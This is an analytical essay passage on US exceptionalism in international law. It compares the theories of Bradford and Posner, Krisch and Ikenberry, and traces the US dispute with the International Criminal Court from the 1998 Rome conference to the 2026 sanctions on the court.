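In *Universal Exceptionalism in International Law*, Bradford and Posner deny that the United States is unusual. They define exceptionalism as the view that one country's values should shape the rules for everyone, and "exemptionalism" as the claim that rules should bind every state but one. By these definitions they find three exceptionalist powers and no exemptionalist ones. The United States wants international law to promote free markets and liberal democracy, and thinks any country may use force against threats to that order. The European Union wants it to advance human rights and social welfare through shared institutions. China insists on strict sovereignty and on lighter duties for poor countries.

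One of their European examples resembles *Medellín*. In 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Al Qaeda, which obliged all states to freeze his assets. The EU's highest court annulled the European freeze in 2008 because it violated his fundamental rights, putting its own constitutional standards ahead of a binding UN decision. In *Medellín*, decided the same year, the US Supreme Court declined to enforce a ruling of the International Court of Justice.

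Bradford and Posner's claim that the United States never seeks exemption is less convincing. They point out that American negotiators wanted the Security Council to authorize ICC investigations, a rule that would have applied to every country. But the United States has a veto in the Council, so the rule would have let it protect its own citizens and left citizens of most other countries exposed. Bradford and Posner concede this advantage and call such arrangements "embedded exemptionalism".

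The United States has also asked for exemptions openly. Krisch (2004) notes in *Imperial International Law* that it pressed for an exemption for its mines in Korea during the landmine negotiations. That request was exemptionalist even on Bradford and Posner's narrow definition.

### Krisch on dominant states

The legal scholar Nico Krisch begins with why a dominant state would want international law at all. Setting a general rule takes less effort than bargaining with every country separately. Weaker states obey rules more willingly when they have had a say in them, so less enforcement is needed. The rules may also outlast the power of the state that shaped them. In return, the dominant state must negotiate with countries that are formally its equals and accept rules that apply to itself.

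Krisch expects a powerful state to use international law where it can and, in the same period, to withdraw where the law constrains it too much. The United States built up the World Trade Organization's dispute system in the 1990s, but in 2001 it rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the biological weapons convention. American officials argued that the checks were too weak on other states and too strict on American industry. Some thought that Western intelligence services would monitor compliance better.

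In *International Law in Times of Hegemony* (2005), Krisch adds that dominant states try to reshape international law to rank some states above others, and that they replace parts of it with their own domestic law. Domestic law suits a powerful state because the state can use it to make rules for foreigners without giving them a vote. Koh's example of the 1980 torture suit fits this description, because it allowed an American court to judge a Paraguayan official without giving any foreign court power over American officials.

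Krisch also comes closest to a statistical study of American ratification, although he only counts treaties and does not control for other causes. He looked at treaties since the Second World War that are deposited with the UN Secretary-General and have more than half of all states as parties. As of January 2004, the United States had joined 60% of them. Other states had joined 79% on average, and the other members of the G-8 (leading industrial countries plus Russia) had joined 93%.

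The count covers only treaties that were already popular elsewhere, which raises the average for other states. It omits treaties kept by other depositaries, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1949 Geneva Conventions, both of which the United States has joined. It also counts countries that attached sweeping reservations as full members. Despite these limits, a gap of 33 points with the rest of the G-8 is too large to dismiss. Britain, France and Russia are powerful too, so the gap must come from something more specific than power, such as American dominance or the Senate.

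Nineteenth-century Britain helps to separate those causes, because it dominated the seas without a two-thirds rule. It resisted several attempts to regulate naval warfare, and the House of Lords blocked ratification of the London Declaration of 1909 on that subject. When talks among many states failed to give Britain the right to search foreign ships for slaves, it obtained that right through separate treaties with individual countries. This supports Krisch's argument. Yet Britain took part in more international arbitrations than any other country during the century. Krisch attributes this to Britain's desire to preserve an order that already favored it, although it could often avoid arbitration that others proposed.

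American history gives some support to the institutional explanation. Krisch acknowledges that the United States was reluctant to join treaties long before it became powerful, partly because of the two-thirds rule. American dominance may have strengthened this reluctance but cannot have created it.

### Ikenberry on self-restraint

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) gives a more hopeful account of dominance. Ikenberry, a political scientist, examined the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and after the Cold War. He argues that a victorious state does better to practice "strategic restraint", accepting limits on its power through shared institutions in return for other states' lasting cooperation. If it dominates them instead, it has to keep overcoming their resistance, and its lead may not last.

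He argues that a larger lead makes this bargain more attractive to both sides. The leading state can more easily give up short-term gains, and weaker states have more to fear from domination or abandonment. Democracies can also make more credible promises, because other governments can see how they reach decisions and try to influence those decisions.

Ikenberry's best example of restraint is the founding of the UN, when the United States accepted a general system of rules even though its lead over other states was at its greatest. But the same settlement included the veto and the protection for domestic affairs that southern senators wanted, so American leaders gave up less freedom than the idea of a binding institution suggests. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's account of restraint but doubts that institutions such as NATO and the WTO bind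 leading states as he claims.

Krisch suggests that American restraint depends less on the size of the country's lead than on how long Americans expect it to last and whether they face a rival. After 1945, Americans thought their superiority might be short-lived, so they had a reason to lock in favorable rules. Competition with the Soviet Union also made them careful with their allies, because an ally's defection would directly benefit the Soviets. A state that expects to keep rising, or wants to remake the world quickly, has less reason to be patient.

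In *Reflections on After Victory*, Ikenberry (2019) reconsiders his theory in light of the Iraq War and the rise of China. The withdrawals of January 2026 are harder to explain with this theory. If the United States is losing ground to China, then by Ikenberry's logic it has more reason to preserve institutions that it helped design. Krisch's account fits the withdrawals better, but perhaps not completely. A post on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, argues that recent American practice has moved beyond the selective withdrawal Krisch described to a more thorough form.

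### What each view predicts

The legalist and sovereigntist rows in the table rest on inference. The other rows extend some theories beyond the subjects their authors studied. Moravcsik, for example, wrote about human rights, not arms inspections.

| View | International courts | Unratified treaties | Ratified treaties | Inspections | Other great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transnational legalists | Cooperation slowly becomes a habit | The United States follows most of the rules anyway | Judges and agencies absorb the rules | Officials accept them more readily with experience | They also comply more as their institutions absorb the rules |
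| New sovereigntists | The United States refuses courts that can overrule its own | Vague or intrusive treaties stay unratified | The United States keeps its word, even when rivals cheat | It refuses those that threaten constitutional rights | They join treaties freely and break them |
| Moravcsik | The Senate resists courts whose rulings could change domestic policy | A conservative minority blocks them | The Senate adds conditions that prevent domestic change | The United States accepts them if 67 senators agree | Those with fewer domestic vetoes ratify more |
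| Bradford and Posner | The United States supports courts that reflect its values | It rejects treaties that reflect other powers' values | It interprets disputed terms in its own favor | It accepts them when the same rule for all serves its interests | They behave the same way in support of different values |
| Krisch | The United States supports courts for others and avoids them itself | It stays out more often as its dominance grows | It limits its duties and resists outside enforcement | It resists them at home and relies on its own intelligence abroad | Other dominant states do the same, while weaker ones accept more limits |
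| Ikenberry | The United States accepts some outside judgment to reassure partners | It joins most of the treaties its partners value | It accepts real limits and keeps to them | It admits inspectors to prove its restraint | Leading democracies bind themselves more credibly than autocracies |

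## The United States and the International Criminal Court

American officials have objected to how the ICC works, especially to a prosecutor who can open cases without any government's approval. They also deny that the court may try Americans at all unless the United States agrees. Better procedures could resolve the first objection, and Ikenberry would expect a leading state to accept a court that had them. Krisch would expect a dominant state to demand an exemption, which is the only thing that could resolve the second objection.

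### When the court can try an American

Article 12 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, lets the court act if the alleged crime took place on a member's territory or the accused is a member's citizen. A ship or aircraft registered in a member state counts as that state's territory. A state outside the treaty can also accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, and the UN Security Council can refer crimes committed anywhere.

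If an American sergeant serving in a member state kills three prisoners there, the International Criminal Court has jurisdiction because the killings took place on a member's territory, even though the United States has not joined the court. To open an investigation on her own initiative, the prosecutor must first persuade a panel of judges that she has a reasonable basis for it. She must then notify the states that would normally handle such a case, including non-members. The United States has a month to reply that it is investigating. If it does, and asks her to stand aside, she must leave the case to American authorities unless the judges authorize her to continue.

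Under the rule lawyers call "complementarity", national courts go first. If an American court-martial gives the sergeant a genuine trial and acquits him, or American investigators look into the killings properly and decide not to charge him, the case is over. The ICC can step in if the United States does nothing, or if ICC judges decide that the American proceedings are a sham to protect him. Even then, the judges may find that three killings by one soldier are not grave enough for an international court. If they issue a warrant, they have no police to enforce it. Member states must arrest the sergeant if he is on their territory, but the United States is not a member and has no such duty.

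If an American sergeant tortured prisoners with a method that the Justice Department had declared lawful, in a program that the president had authorized, American prosecutors would probably not charge him. They would have even less reason to charge the officials who approved the program. Complementarity gives much more protection to a country that punishes soldiers for breaking its rules than to one whose rules permitted the alleged crime. This helps explain American resistance to the court, since such a case could lead to charges against a cabinet secretary or a president.

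### What the United States won and lost in Rome

At the 1998 conference in Rome, most governments refused the American demand that the Security Council, with its veto, control which situations reached the court. The American delegation still obtained a good deal. David Scheffer, the ambassador who led it, listed many of its gains when he testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a week after the conference. The final text contains these safeguards:

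- National authorities go first, and non-members can claim this right too.
- Judges must approve any investigation that the prosecutor opens on her own initiative.
- The Security Council can suspend a case for a year at a time.
- The court is to concentrate on war crimes that form part of a plan or policy, or that happen on a large scale.
- A government can withhold information that would harm its national security.
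- Under Article 98, the court may not ask a member to hand over a suspect if doing so would break certain agreements with the country that sent him there.

The conference refused to require the consent of the accused's own state. On the last evening, July 17, the United States proposed an amendment that would have stopped the court from trying non-members' officials and soldiers for official acts without their governments' consent. Norway moved to take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 113 votes to 17. Delegates then adopted the treaty by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The conference kept no record of how each state voted, but the United States, China and Israel said publicly that they had opposed the treaty.

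The United States won most of what it wanted on procedure. It lost the argument over whether the prosecutor should be able to start cases independently, which was a real disagreement about how the court works. But its two largest demands would have let it decide whether an American stood trial, either by using its Security Council veto or by withholding consent.

### The argument over non-party nationals

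The American legal argument begins with the undisputed rule, in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that a treaty cannot create obligations for a state without its consent. The United States did not consent to the Rome Statute, so American officials argue that other countries cannot use it to give a new court jurisdiction over Americans.

Defenders of the court's jurisdiction over American soldiers usually argue that the host country has merely passed the court its own power to try them. The law professor Madeline Morris, in *High Crimes and Misconceptions* (2001), doubts that a state can pass on this power so freely. When a host country tries an American, the two governments can negotiate, and the host must consider its relations with Washington. An international court has no such relationship to protect, and its rulings matter far beyond the two countries.

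Morris's argument is strongest when the charge concerns official policy, because the judges then have to decide whether the United States itself acted lawfully. The International Court of Justice could not hear that dispute without American consent, but the ICC can reach the same question by trying an American sergeant. The requirement of state consent would protect very little if other states could avoid it by naming an official as the defendant.

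Michael Newton, a law professor at Vanderbilt, adds an argument based on the agreements that govern American troops abroad. Many of these limit the host country's power to prosecute, and the agreement with Afghanistan gave the United States exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its forces. Newton argues that if Afghanistan could not try an American soldier, it could not give the court the power to do so.

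The American position also has some historical support. At Nuremberg, the Allies were acting as the government of a defeated Germany. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rested on the Security Council's authority, which states accept when they join the UN. In 2010 even the ICC's members accepted the American position for the crime of aggression, agreeing that the court could not try citizens of non-members for it. They evidently did not think this limit would make the court unworkable.

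The court's defenders reply that the Rome Statute places no obligation on the United States, which does not have to arrest anyone, hand over evidence or pay dues. The defendant is an individual, not the United States. ABC Color's *La UE se declara dispuesta a adoptar “todas las medidas necesarias”* (2026) reports that Ireland's attorney general, Rossa Fanning, speaking for the European Union in December 2026, told the court's members that the court does not act against sovereign states.

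Defenders also note that the United States has joined treaties against hijacking and hostage-taking that let it try foreigners even if their own governments have not joined. The Nuremberg judges wrote that the Allies had "done together what any one of them might have done singly". Defenders say that a host country that promises not to prosecute under the agreements on troops still has the power to do so and has only agreed not to use it. ICC appeals judges declined to settle this question in 2020 and left it for a later challenge.

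The reply works well for a sergeant who murdered prisoners, since nobody doubts that murder was a crime where he committed it. It is less complete when a sergeant followed an official program, because convicting him would also condemn the program. But the American argument would shield Russian officers in Ukraine as well, which American governments have been unwilling to accept.

### From signature to non-surrender agreements

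President Clinton signed the treaty on December 31, 2000, the last day states could sign it. He said that a signatory would have more influence over how the court developed. He also called the treaty significantly flawed and recommended that his successor not send it to the Senate until the court had met American concerns.

On May 6, 2002, John Bolton wrote to the UN Secretary-General on behalf of the Bush administration that the United States did not intend to join the International Criminal Court and that its signature on the court's founding treaty created no legal obligations. In August, Bush signed the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which barred most American cooperation with the court and cut off military aid to many of its members. The act was nicknamed "the Hague Invasion Act" because it authorized force to free Americans in the court's custody. But a senator's amendment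 allowed the United States to help international courts prosecute foreigners.

The Act's name refers to soldiers, but its findings also mention the risk that the court might prosecute "the President and other senior elected and appointed officials". President Trump later quoted this passage in *Executive Order 14203* (2025) to justify his sanctions.

The United States also asked other governments for exemptions from the court's jurisdiction. In the summer of 2002 it vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia, and the Security Council then gave peacekeepers from states that had not joined the court a one-year exemption. The Council renewed the exemption in 2003. In 2004, after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq became public, the United States could not get enough votes for another renewal and dropped its request.

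Bilateral non-surrender agreements lasted longer. Each partner promised not to hand Americans to the court without Washington's permission. The administration relied on Article 98, but the EU objected that the article covered only people whom a government had sent abroad, such as soldiers and diplomats. The American drafts covered every US citizen, including tourists and business travelers. More than 100 governments eventually signed such agreements.

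Many of the court's members refused American requests to weaken their commitment to it, even though they could lose military aid. In July 2003 the administration suspended aid to about 35 countries, including Brazil and South Africa. *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007), by the political scientist Judith Kelley, uses this campaign to study why states keep their promises. It is usually hard to tell whether a treaty changes what a state does, because governments tend to join treaties that they would have followed anyway. In this case, the United States was giving governments a reason to weaken a commitment they had already made.

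Kelley found that members were more likely to refuse if they had strongly supported the court from the beginning and if they respected the rule of law at home. Differences in how much they depended on the United States alone could not explain the refusals. Some governments said they had made a commitment and meant to keep it. Kelley cannot fully separate loyalty to the court from a general habit of keeping promises, since the same countries often have both. Her results still count against Goldsmith and Posner's view that law has no independent influence on states, and they support Koh's view that countries with strong legal institutions absorb the rules they accept.

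The policy also hurt American interests, as Ikenberry's theory would predict. The general in charge of American forces in Latin America told Congress that the aid cuts were reducing American contact with the region's officers and leaving room for China. Congress dropped the limits on military training in 2006 and the remaining restrictions on military aid in 2008, but it kept the authorization to free Americans by force.

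### Afghanistan and the first sanctions

Afghanistan joined the court in 2003, while American forces were fighting there. In November 2017 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, asked the judges to let her investigate the Taliban, Afghan government forces, American soldiers and the CIA. She alleged that the Americans had tortured prisoners, some of them at secret CIA sites in Poland, Romania and Lithuania, which are also members of the court. The Obama administration had decided not to prosecute interrogators who followed the Justice Department's legal advice, so American investigations were unlikely to end Bensouda's case.

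The first Trump administration revoked Bensouda's American visa in April 2019. Days later, a panel of judges refused her request to open an investigation. They accepted that there was a reasonable basis to believe crimes had taken place but thought an investigation was unlikely to succeed, partly because governments would not cooperate. Appeals judges reversed this decision in March 2020. That June, President Trump issued an order allowing sanctions on court officials, and in September his administration sanctioned Bensouda and one of her senior staff.

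President Biden revoked the order in April 2021. His Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, called the sanctions inappropriate and ineffective but said the United States still objected to the court's claim of jurisdiction over citizens of non-members, including Americans and Israelis. In September 2021 Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, cited limited resources and announced that he would concentrate on crimes by the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State.

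Khan's decision did not settle the dispute. Turan (2026) explains in *US launches campaign to dismantle ICC to protect 'American sovereignty'* that the court never formally closed the Afghanistan case. The State Department complains that the court "refused to close" it. An American veteran of Afghanistan could reasonably want more assurance than a prosecutor's statement of priorities, since the next prosecutor could change those priorities.

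American voters do not appear to have demanded resistance to the International Criminal Court. In a survey experiment, *Human Rights versus National Interests* (2019), the political scientist Kelebogile Zvobgo showed respondents different arguments about the court and then asked whether the United States should join it. Arguments about human rights increased support for joining, while arguments about national interests reduced it. Respondents' views on the investigation of Americans over Afghanistan were largely consistent with their views on joining.

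A short message in an online survey only weakly resembles the campaign that would follow if the court charged an American soldier. Support could fall quickly once voters saw the soldier as a defendant. Yet Zvobgo's results fit Moravcsik's claim that public opinion is not the main obstacle, and they suggest that presidents have some freedom to shift opinion in either direction.

### The 2025 order and its targets

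Trump restored the sanctions program in February 2025, less than three months after the court had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. His order declares a national emergency over any attempt by the court to investigate, arrest, detain or prosecute a "protected person". The term covers Americans and citizens of NATO members and other designated allies, unless their government has joined the court or consented to its jurisdiction. The State Department can freeze the American assets of foreigners who take part in such a case or materially assist it.

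The order thus uses sanctions to enforce the consent rule that the conference in Rome rejected. In its notice designating Judge Kimberly Prost, published on govinfo, the US government accuses her of acting "without consent of that person's country of nationality". Prost was one of three judges the administration sanctioned in 2025 for the 2020 appeals ruling on Afghanistan. In *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025) cited two other judges' votes against an Israeli appeal, cast only three days earlier.

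The order also appears to cover Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president now on trial in The Hague, because the Philippines left the court in 2019 and is a designated American ally. Washington has shown little interest in protecting him, and the administration has built its public case around Americans and Israelis. If it objected equally to every trial without state consent, it would presumably have said more about Duterte's.

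By August 2026, the administration had sanctioned 13 ICC judges and prosecution officials, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane. In November, Akane (2026) told the UN General Assembly in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations* that nine of the court's 18 judges were under American sanctions. The administration has also sanctioned three Palestinian human rights groups and Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories.

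Opponents have challenged the program in seven American lawsuits, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which filed one of them with three other organizations on August 11. In July 2025, a federal judge in Maine ruled that the order probably violated the freedom of speech of two American human rights advocates who wanted to keep working with the prosecutor. On May 13, 2026, a federal court in Washington blocked the sanctions on Albanese, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury’s Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). Three ICC judges sued in June, and Koh later testified for them.

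These cases mostly concern American rights and the limits of presidential power. The plaintiffs could end the sanctions without any American judge deciding whether the ICC may try Americans. American courts might therefore restrain the president's methods, as Koh would hope, and leave the claim of exemption intact.

### Sanctions on the whole court

The campaign that Rubio announced in July 2026 targeted more than individual officials. Turan quotes the State Department's plan to "systematically disable the ICC’s ability to operate". The administration said it would look more closely at countries that relied on American assistance while supporting the court. Jewish Insider reports that the administration also asked other non-members of the court to join the campaign.

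Reuters reported that the administration backed sanctions partly to prevent future attempts to hold Trump or his officials accountable for military action abroad (Geo News, 2026). Rubio mentioned activists' calls for prosecutions over American strikes on boats that officials say were carrying drugs. Such a case is legally possible because Article 12 covers boats registered in member states. It would also concern presidential policy, and an American court-martial of individual sailors would not be enough to stop it.

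On October 9, 2026, the administration sanctioned the court itself. Americans may no longer do business with it without a license, and its property in the United States or held by Americans is frozen. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that the Treasury issued four licenses, which cover some of the court's operations, its computer services, pensions and certain detainees. The broadest expires on April 7, 2027. The sanctions do not automatically apply to court employees. Banks, insurers and software companies must work out whether they can keep the court as a customer.

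Rubio said in a video, reported in ETV Bharat's *US Hits International Criminal Court With Sweeping Sanctions* (2026), that both American parties reject the court's power over Americans. Blinken's 2021 statement supports that claim. But the parties' shared legal position does not mean they agree on closing the court. The previous Democratic administration lifted sanctions while holding the same view of jurisdiction.

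The State Department described the licenses as a chance for members to negotiate. According to Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump*, American officials want the court to drop its investigation of Israeli leaders and want members to amend the Rome Statute to exempt Trump administration officials. These demands suggest that procedure is not the main American objection, since both concern who can stand trial and neither would make the court fairer or more careful for anyone else.

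On July 24, the court's members removed Prosecutor Khan from office for serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty. His removal is evidence that members can control a prosecutor, which weakens Rubio's complaint that the court's officials answer to nobody. However, it concerned Khan's personal behavior and did not limit his successor's legal powers. Washington widened its sanctions eleven weeks later.

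### The members' response

The bureau that represents the court's members between meetings responded by calling on the United States to revoke the measures immediately and on other governments to stand firm (ICC, *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*). The law professor Ezequiel Jimenez Martinez (2026) objected in the title of his commentary, *Regret Is Not a Defence*.

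The sanctions had already disrupted the members' annual assembly, which was supposed to meet at the UN in New York. In *Governing Under Siege* (2026), Jimenez Martinez explains that the bureau moved it to The Hague because of the sanctions on court officials and American visa restrictions, and cut the session from eleven days to eight. It opened on November 30 and was due to end on December 7. Members had to elect six judges, prepare to choose Khan's successor, and decide how to keep the court running after April.

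According to *ICC under US sanctions* (2026), the court had begun to prepare by replacing Microsoft products with open-source software and paying staff part of their salaries in advance. Japan, the largest contributor, paid its annual dues early. The court has found it harder to replace its banks, since almost any large bank needs access to dollars. Diplomats were discussing whether the European Central Bank could hold the court's money, and wanted a solution by mid-February. One project to provide medical care to victims has already fallen more than a year behind because a partner organization withdrew over the sanctions.

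Human rights groups want the EU to activate its blocking statute, a law meant to protect European companies from other countries' sanctions. Fanning called for the immediate removal of the American measures and for continued access to banks, but he announced no specific protection. He also said the temporary licenses had created room for diplomacy. His response was more cautious than that of many governments in 2003, when they could refuse a non-surrender agreement and accept the loss of some aid. A government can no longer protect the court just by refusing American demands, because private companies would still have to choose between the court and the American market.

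Members disagreed about how much to offer. Diplomats discussed ending the court's power to try sitting heads of state, and one proposal would have exempted soldiers on international missions, which would address the worry that American officials have most often expressed in public. Immunity for heads of state would protect Trump while he is in office, but it would also protect Netanyahu and Vladimir Putin, whom the court wants to arrest over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had recently endorsed a declaration that raised concerns about state consent and the immunity of officials.

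Human Rights Watch lists seven other members that had decided to withdraw from the court over the previous year: Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Naoero (Nauru) and Tajikistan. It does not attribute all these decisions to American pressure, and Tajikistan had its own reason to leave because it had twice failed to arrest Putin when he visited. Hungary, however, had canceled its withdrawal.

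Even members that wanted to give Washington what it asked for could not easily do so by April. Two-thirds of members would have to approve an amendment to the Rome Statute, and *ICC under US sanctions* estimates that they could not vote before December 2027. A change to Article 12 would then take effect only a year after seven-eighths of members, or 110 of the current 125, had ratified it. Before the main license expires, members could at most issue a political statement about how they think the court should use its powers, and that statement would not bind its judges.

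## Support for international courts that judge others

The United States denies that the ICC has the authority to try Americans, yet it has helped international courts pursue German, Serbian, Rwandan, Sudanese, Libyan and Russian suspects. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a double standard. American officials answer that they apply the same rule to everyone. Ambassador Anne Patterson said at the UN Security Council's *5158th meeting* (2005) that the ICC should investigate citizens of a country that has not joined the court only if that country consents or the Security Council decides it should. If American governments have followed this rule, and accepted it when it worked against Americans, they can support trials of foreigners without hypocrisy.

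### Nuremberg, Yugoslavia and Rwanda

In August 1945, four Allied governments agreed on a charter that let the Nuremberg tribunal try only people who had acted for the European Axis countries, so no Allied officer could stand trial there. The lawyer for Karl Dönitz, the admiral who had commanded Germany's submarines, still raised Allied conduct by obtaining written answers from Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific Fleet. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. The judges convicted Dönitz but said they had not based his sentence on his breaches of the law of submarine warfare. Jackson had promised that Americans would live by the rules they laid down for others, but because the judges had no power over Americans, they could honor that promise only by being more lenient with a German defendant.

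Germany consented to the Nuremberg tribunal only in the sense that the Allies, who were governing Germany, agreed to it. The later tribunals had a firmer legal basis. With strong American support, the Security Council created one for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and one for Rwanda in 1994. Rwanda, then a Council member, had asked for a tribunal but cast the only vote against this one, partly because its judges could not impose the death penalty. The decision bound Rwanda anyway. Americans had little to fear from the Rwanda tribunal because it could try only crimes committed in 1994, in Rwanda or by Rwandans in neighboring countries.

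The Yugoslav tribunal, by contrast, could try people of any nationality for crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia since 1991. Its mandate had no end date, so American pilots came under its jurisdiction when NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. The United States could not use its veto to protect them, because removing them from that jurisdiction would have required a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. The tribunal could also take cases away from national courts, which the ICC cannot do if those courts are working properly.

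The prosecutor's office reviewed complaints about the bombing. The White House said any inquiry into the pilots' conduct would be unjustified, and NATO answered the reviewers' questions only in general terms. In June 2000 the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, announced that she had no basis for an investigation. The United States had accepted a court that could have tried its forces, which counts against the charge of a double standard. But in the next decade it got the Security Council to exempt Americans in advance.

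### Exemptions in Security Council resolutions

The Coalition for the ICC's *Compilation of documents on SC Res 1422/1487* (2016) reports that in May 2002 the United States announced it would oppose renewing any UN peacekeeping mission unless the Security Council protected American peacekeepers from the ICC. After the United States vetoed the renewal of the Bosnia mission, and after three weeks of negotiation, the Council unanimously granted a one-year exemption in Resolution 1422, according to *Security Council Grants US 12-month Immunity From International Court* (Meyerstein, 2002).

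The resolution relied on Article 16 of the Rome Statute, which lets the Council suspend a case for a year by making a request to the court. The United Nations' *Press Release SC/7450* (2002) describes this as a power to be used case by case. The Council instead used it before any case existed, for everyone serving in a UN operation who came from a state that had not joined the Statute. It also said it intended to repeat the request every July for as long as necessary. Canada, Brazil, New Zealand and South Africa protested that the Council had no right to change the meaning of a treaty, and that annual renewals would amount to a permanent obstacle.

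Before this exemption lapsed in 2004, the United States had obtained a more durable one in a 2003 resolution on Liberia. It asked for the same protection in 2005, when the Council considered referring the atrocities in Darfur, in western Sudan, to the ICC. The Bush administration preferred a new tribunal in Africa and threatened a veto, according to Sudan Tribune's *UN Council refers Darfur crimes to Hague tribunal*. France had drafted the resolution but disliked the exemption, so Britain took over as sponsor. The resolution passed with eleven votes in favor and none against, while the United States, China, Algeria and Brazil abstained.

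Paragraph 6 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1593* (2005) gives countries that have not joined the ICC exclusive jurisdiction over what their personnel do in Sudan during operations authorized by the Council or the African Union, unless they waive it. The clause has no expiry date, and its wording excludes other countries' courts as well as the ICC. If an American peacekeeper killed a civilian during such an operation, only an American court could try him. Denmark and France immediately resisted that reading. The Danish delegate said the clause did not affect states' power to prosecute war crimes and torture wherever they happen, and the French delegate said French courts would interpret it for themselves.

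Patterson told the Council that it had included the exemption "at our request". Brazil wanted the ICC to take the case but abstained because of the exemption. The Philippines voted in favor but said that paragraph 6, which contained the exemption, was killing the court's credibility, "softly, perhaps, but killing it nevertheless". The resolution also barred the UN from paying for the investigation, and Patterson threatened to withhold American funds if anyone tried to change that.

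The Obama administration went further in February 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi's forces were killing protesters in Libya. The record of the UN Security Council's *6491st meeting* (2011) lists the United States among the sponsors of Resolution 1970, which referred the situation to the ICC by 15 votes to none. Paragraph 6 of the resolution, printed in the United Nations' *In Swift, Decisive Action, Security Council Imposes Tough Measures on Libyan Regime* (2011), again gave non-member states' own courts exclusive jurisdiction over their people. Three weeks later the Council authorized the use of force, and NATO countries began bombing. The exemption covered American pilots in the campaign, but British and French pilots could still face the ICC because their countries had joined it.

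The ICC might not have to honor these clauses. AMICC (2011), a coalition of American organizations that supports the court, points out that the Council can give orders to UN members but not to separate international organizations such as the ICC. The court has never had to rule on the question, because its prosecutors have not charged an American over Darfur or Libya.

### Did Sudan and Libya consent?

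After the Security Council voted to refer Darfur to the ICC, Sudan's ambassador observed that the Council had exempted people whose countries had not joined the court, and that Sudan had not joined it either. The American reply is that Sudan had joined the UN, and Article 25 of the UN Charter commits members to carry out the Council's decisions, including the referral. Libya was bound in the same way. Libya's diplomats in New York also asked for its referral, but they had broken with Gaddafi and could hardly consent on behalf of the government whose leaders faced prosecution.

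The distinction is legally sound. Sudan and Libya had accepted the Council's authority in a treaty, while the United States had accepted no treaty that lets the ICC's prosecutor investigate Americans on her own initiative. Patterson could therefore oppose an investigation of Americans in Afghanistan, which the Council had not requested, and allow one in Darfur, which it had.

But the distinction does not make the treatment of the United States and Sudan equal, because the United States can veto a Security Council referral to the International Criminal Court and Sudan could not. Bradford and Posner call this "embedded exemptionalism", and other permanent members benefit from it too. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria that the United States supported.

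Paragraph 6, the exemption the United States requested, is harder to defend. The United States is also a UN member, so if joining the UN counts as consent to ICC cases against Sudanese suspects, it should also count for Americans who commit crimes in Darfur. A case against such an American would have met Patterson's test, because the Council had referred Darfur to the court.

Patterson offered two other justifications. She noted that even states that joined the ICC could opt out of its jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years, and argued that it was only fair to protect states that had never joined. But that option was temporary and did not cover genocide or crimes against humanity, whereas paragraph 6 has no time limit and covers every crime. She also argued that helping the UN or the African Union should not put a country's people in jeopardy, and promised that the United States would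 discipline its own. This is a reasonable argument for encouraging countries to send peacekeepers, but it has nothing to do with consent, and a country that genuinely prosecutes its own soldiers is already protected by complementarity.

### Help with Russian war crimes

The case of Ukraine met neither of Patterson's conditions. Russia had not joined the ICC or consented to its jurisdiction, and it could veto any referral by the Security Council. The court relied on Ukraine's acceptance of its authority over crimes on Ukrainian soil, the same basis for jurisdiction that American governments had rejected in Afghanistan.

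Earlier American help had mostly avoided this problem. Under the 2002 exception for cases against foreigners, known as the Dodd amendment, the Obama administration helped bring in two fugitives, the Congolese warlord Bosco Ntaganda and Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Ugandan rebel group the Lord's Resistance Army. Both cases arose in countries that had joined the court. Just Security's *Unpacking New Legislation on US Support for the International Criminal Court* explains that presidents had been willing to set aside other American concerns about the ICC when they wanted its help, but had treated the objection about non-members as final.

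In December 2022, Congress made it easier to help the ICC with its Ukraine investigation. American agencies had interpreted the Dodd amendment as allowing help only after someone had been accused, so they could not help prosecutors identify suspects. The new law removed that obstacle for Ukraine. It also permitted direct funding, which an older law had barred, and let ICC investigators work on the Ukraine case in the United States if the Attorney General agreed.

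The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* forbids using this money to support cases against Americans or "covered allied persons". That group, like the one in Trump's 2025 order, excludes people from allied countries that have consented to the court's jurisdiction. The law thus denies funds for cases against Americans and Israelis because their countries have not consented, but permits funds for cases against Russians, whose country has not consented either.

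President Biden called the ICC's arrest warrant for Putin justified but withheld evidence from the court for months. The Pentagon argued privately that any cooperation could lead to politicized prosecutions of American troops, according to Reuters' *Biden orders US to share Russian war crimes evidence with ICC* (2023). Biden overruled the Pentagon in July 2023. According to Just Security's *Biden’s Cooperation with the ICC Is a Step Toward Embracing Reality*, the government could now share evidence such as satellite images of camps holding deported Ukrainian children, or intercepted messages showing who commanded a Russian unit.

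The consent defense fails on Ukraine. Patterson had said that trying non-members' citizens "strikes at the essence of the nature of sovereignty". A government that believes this should not help a court do it, even if its officials say that handing over evidence does not concede the legal point.

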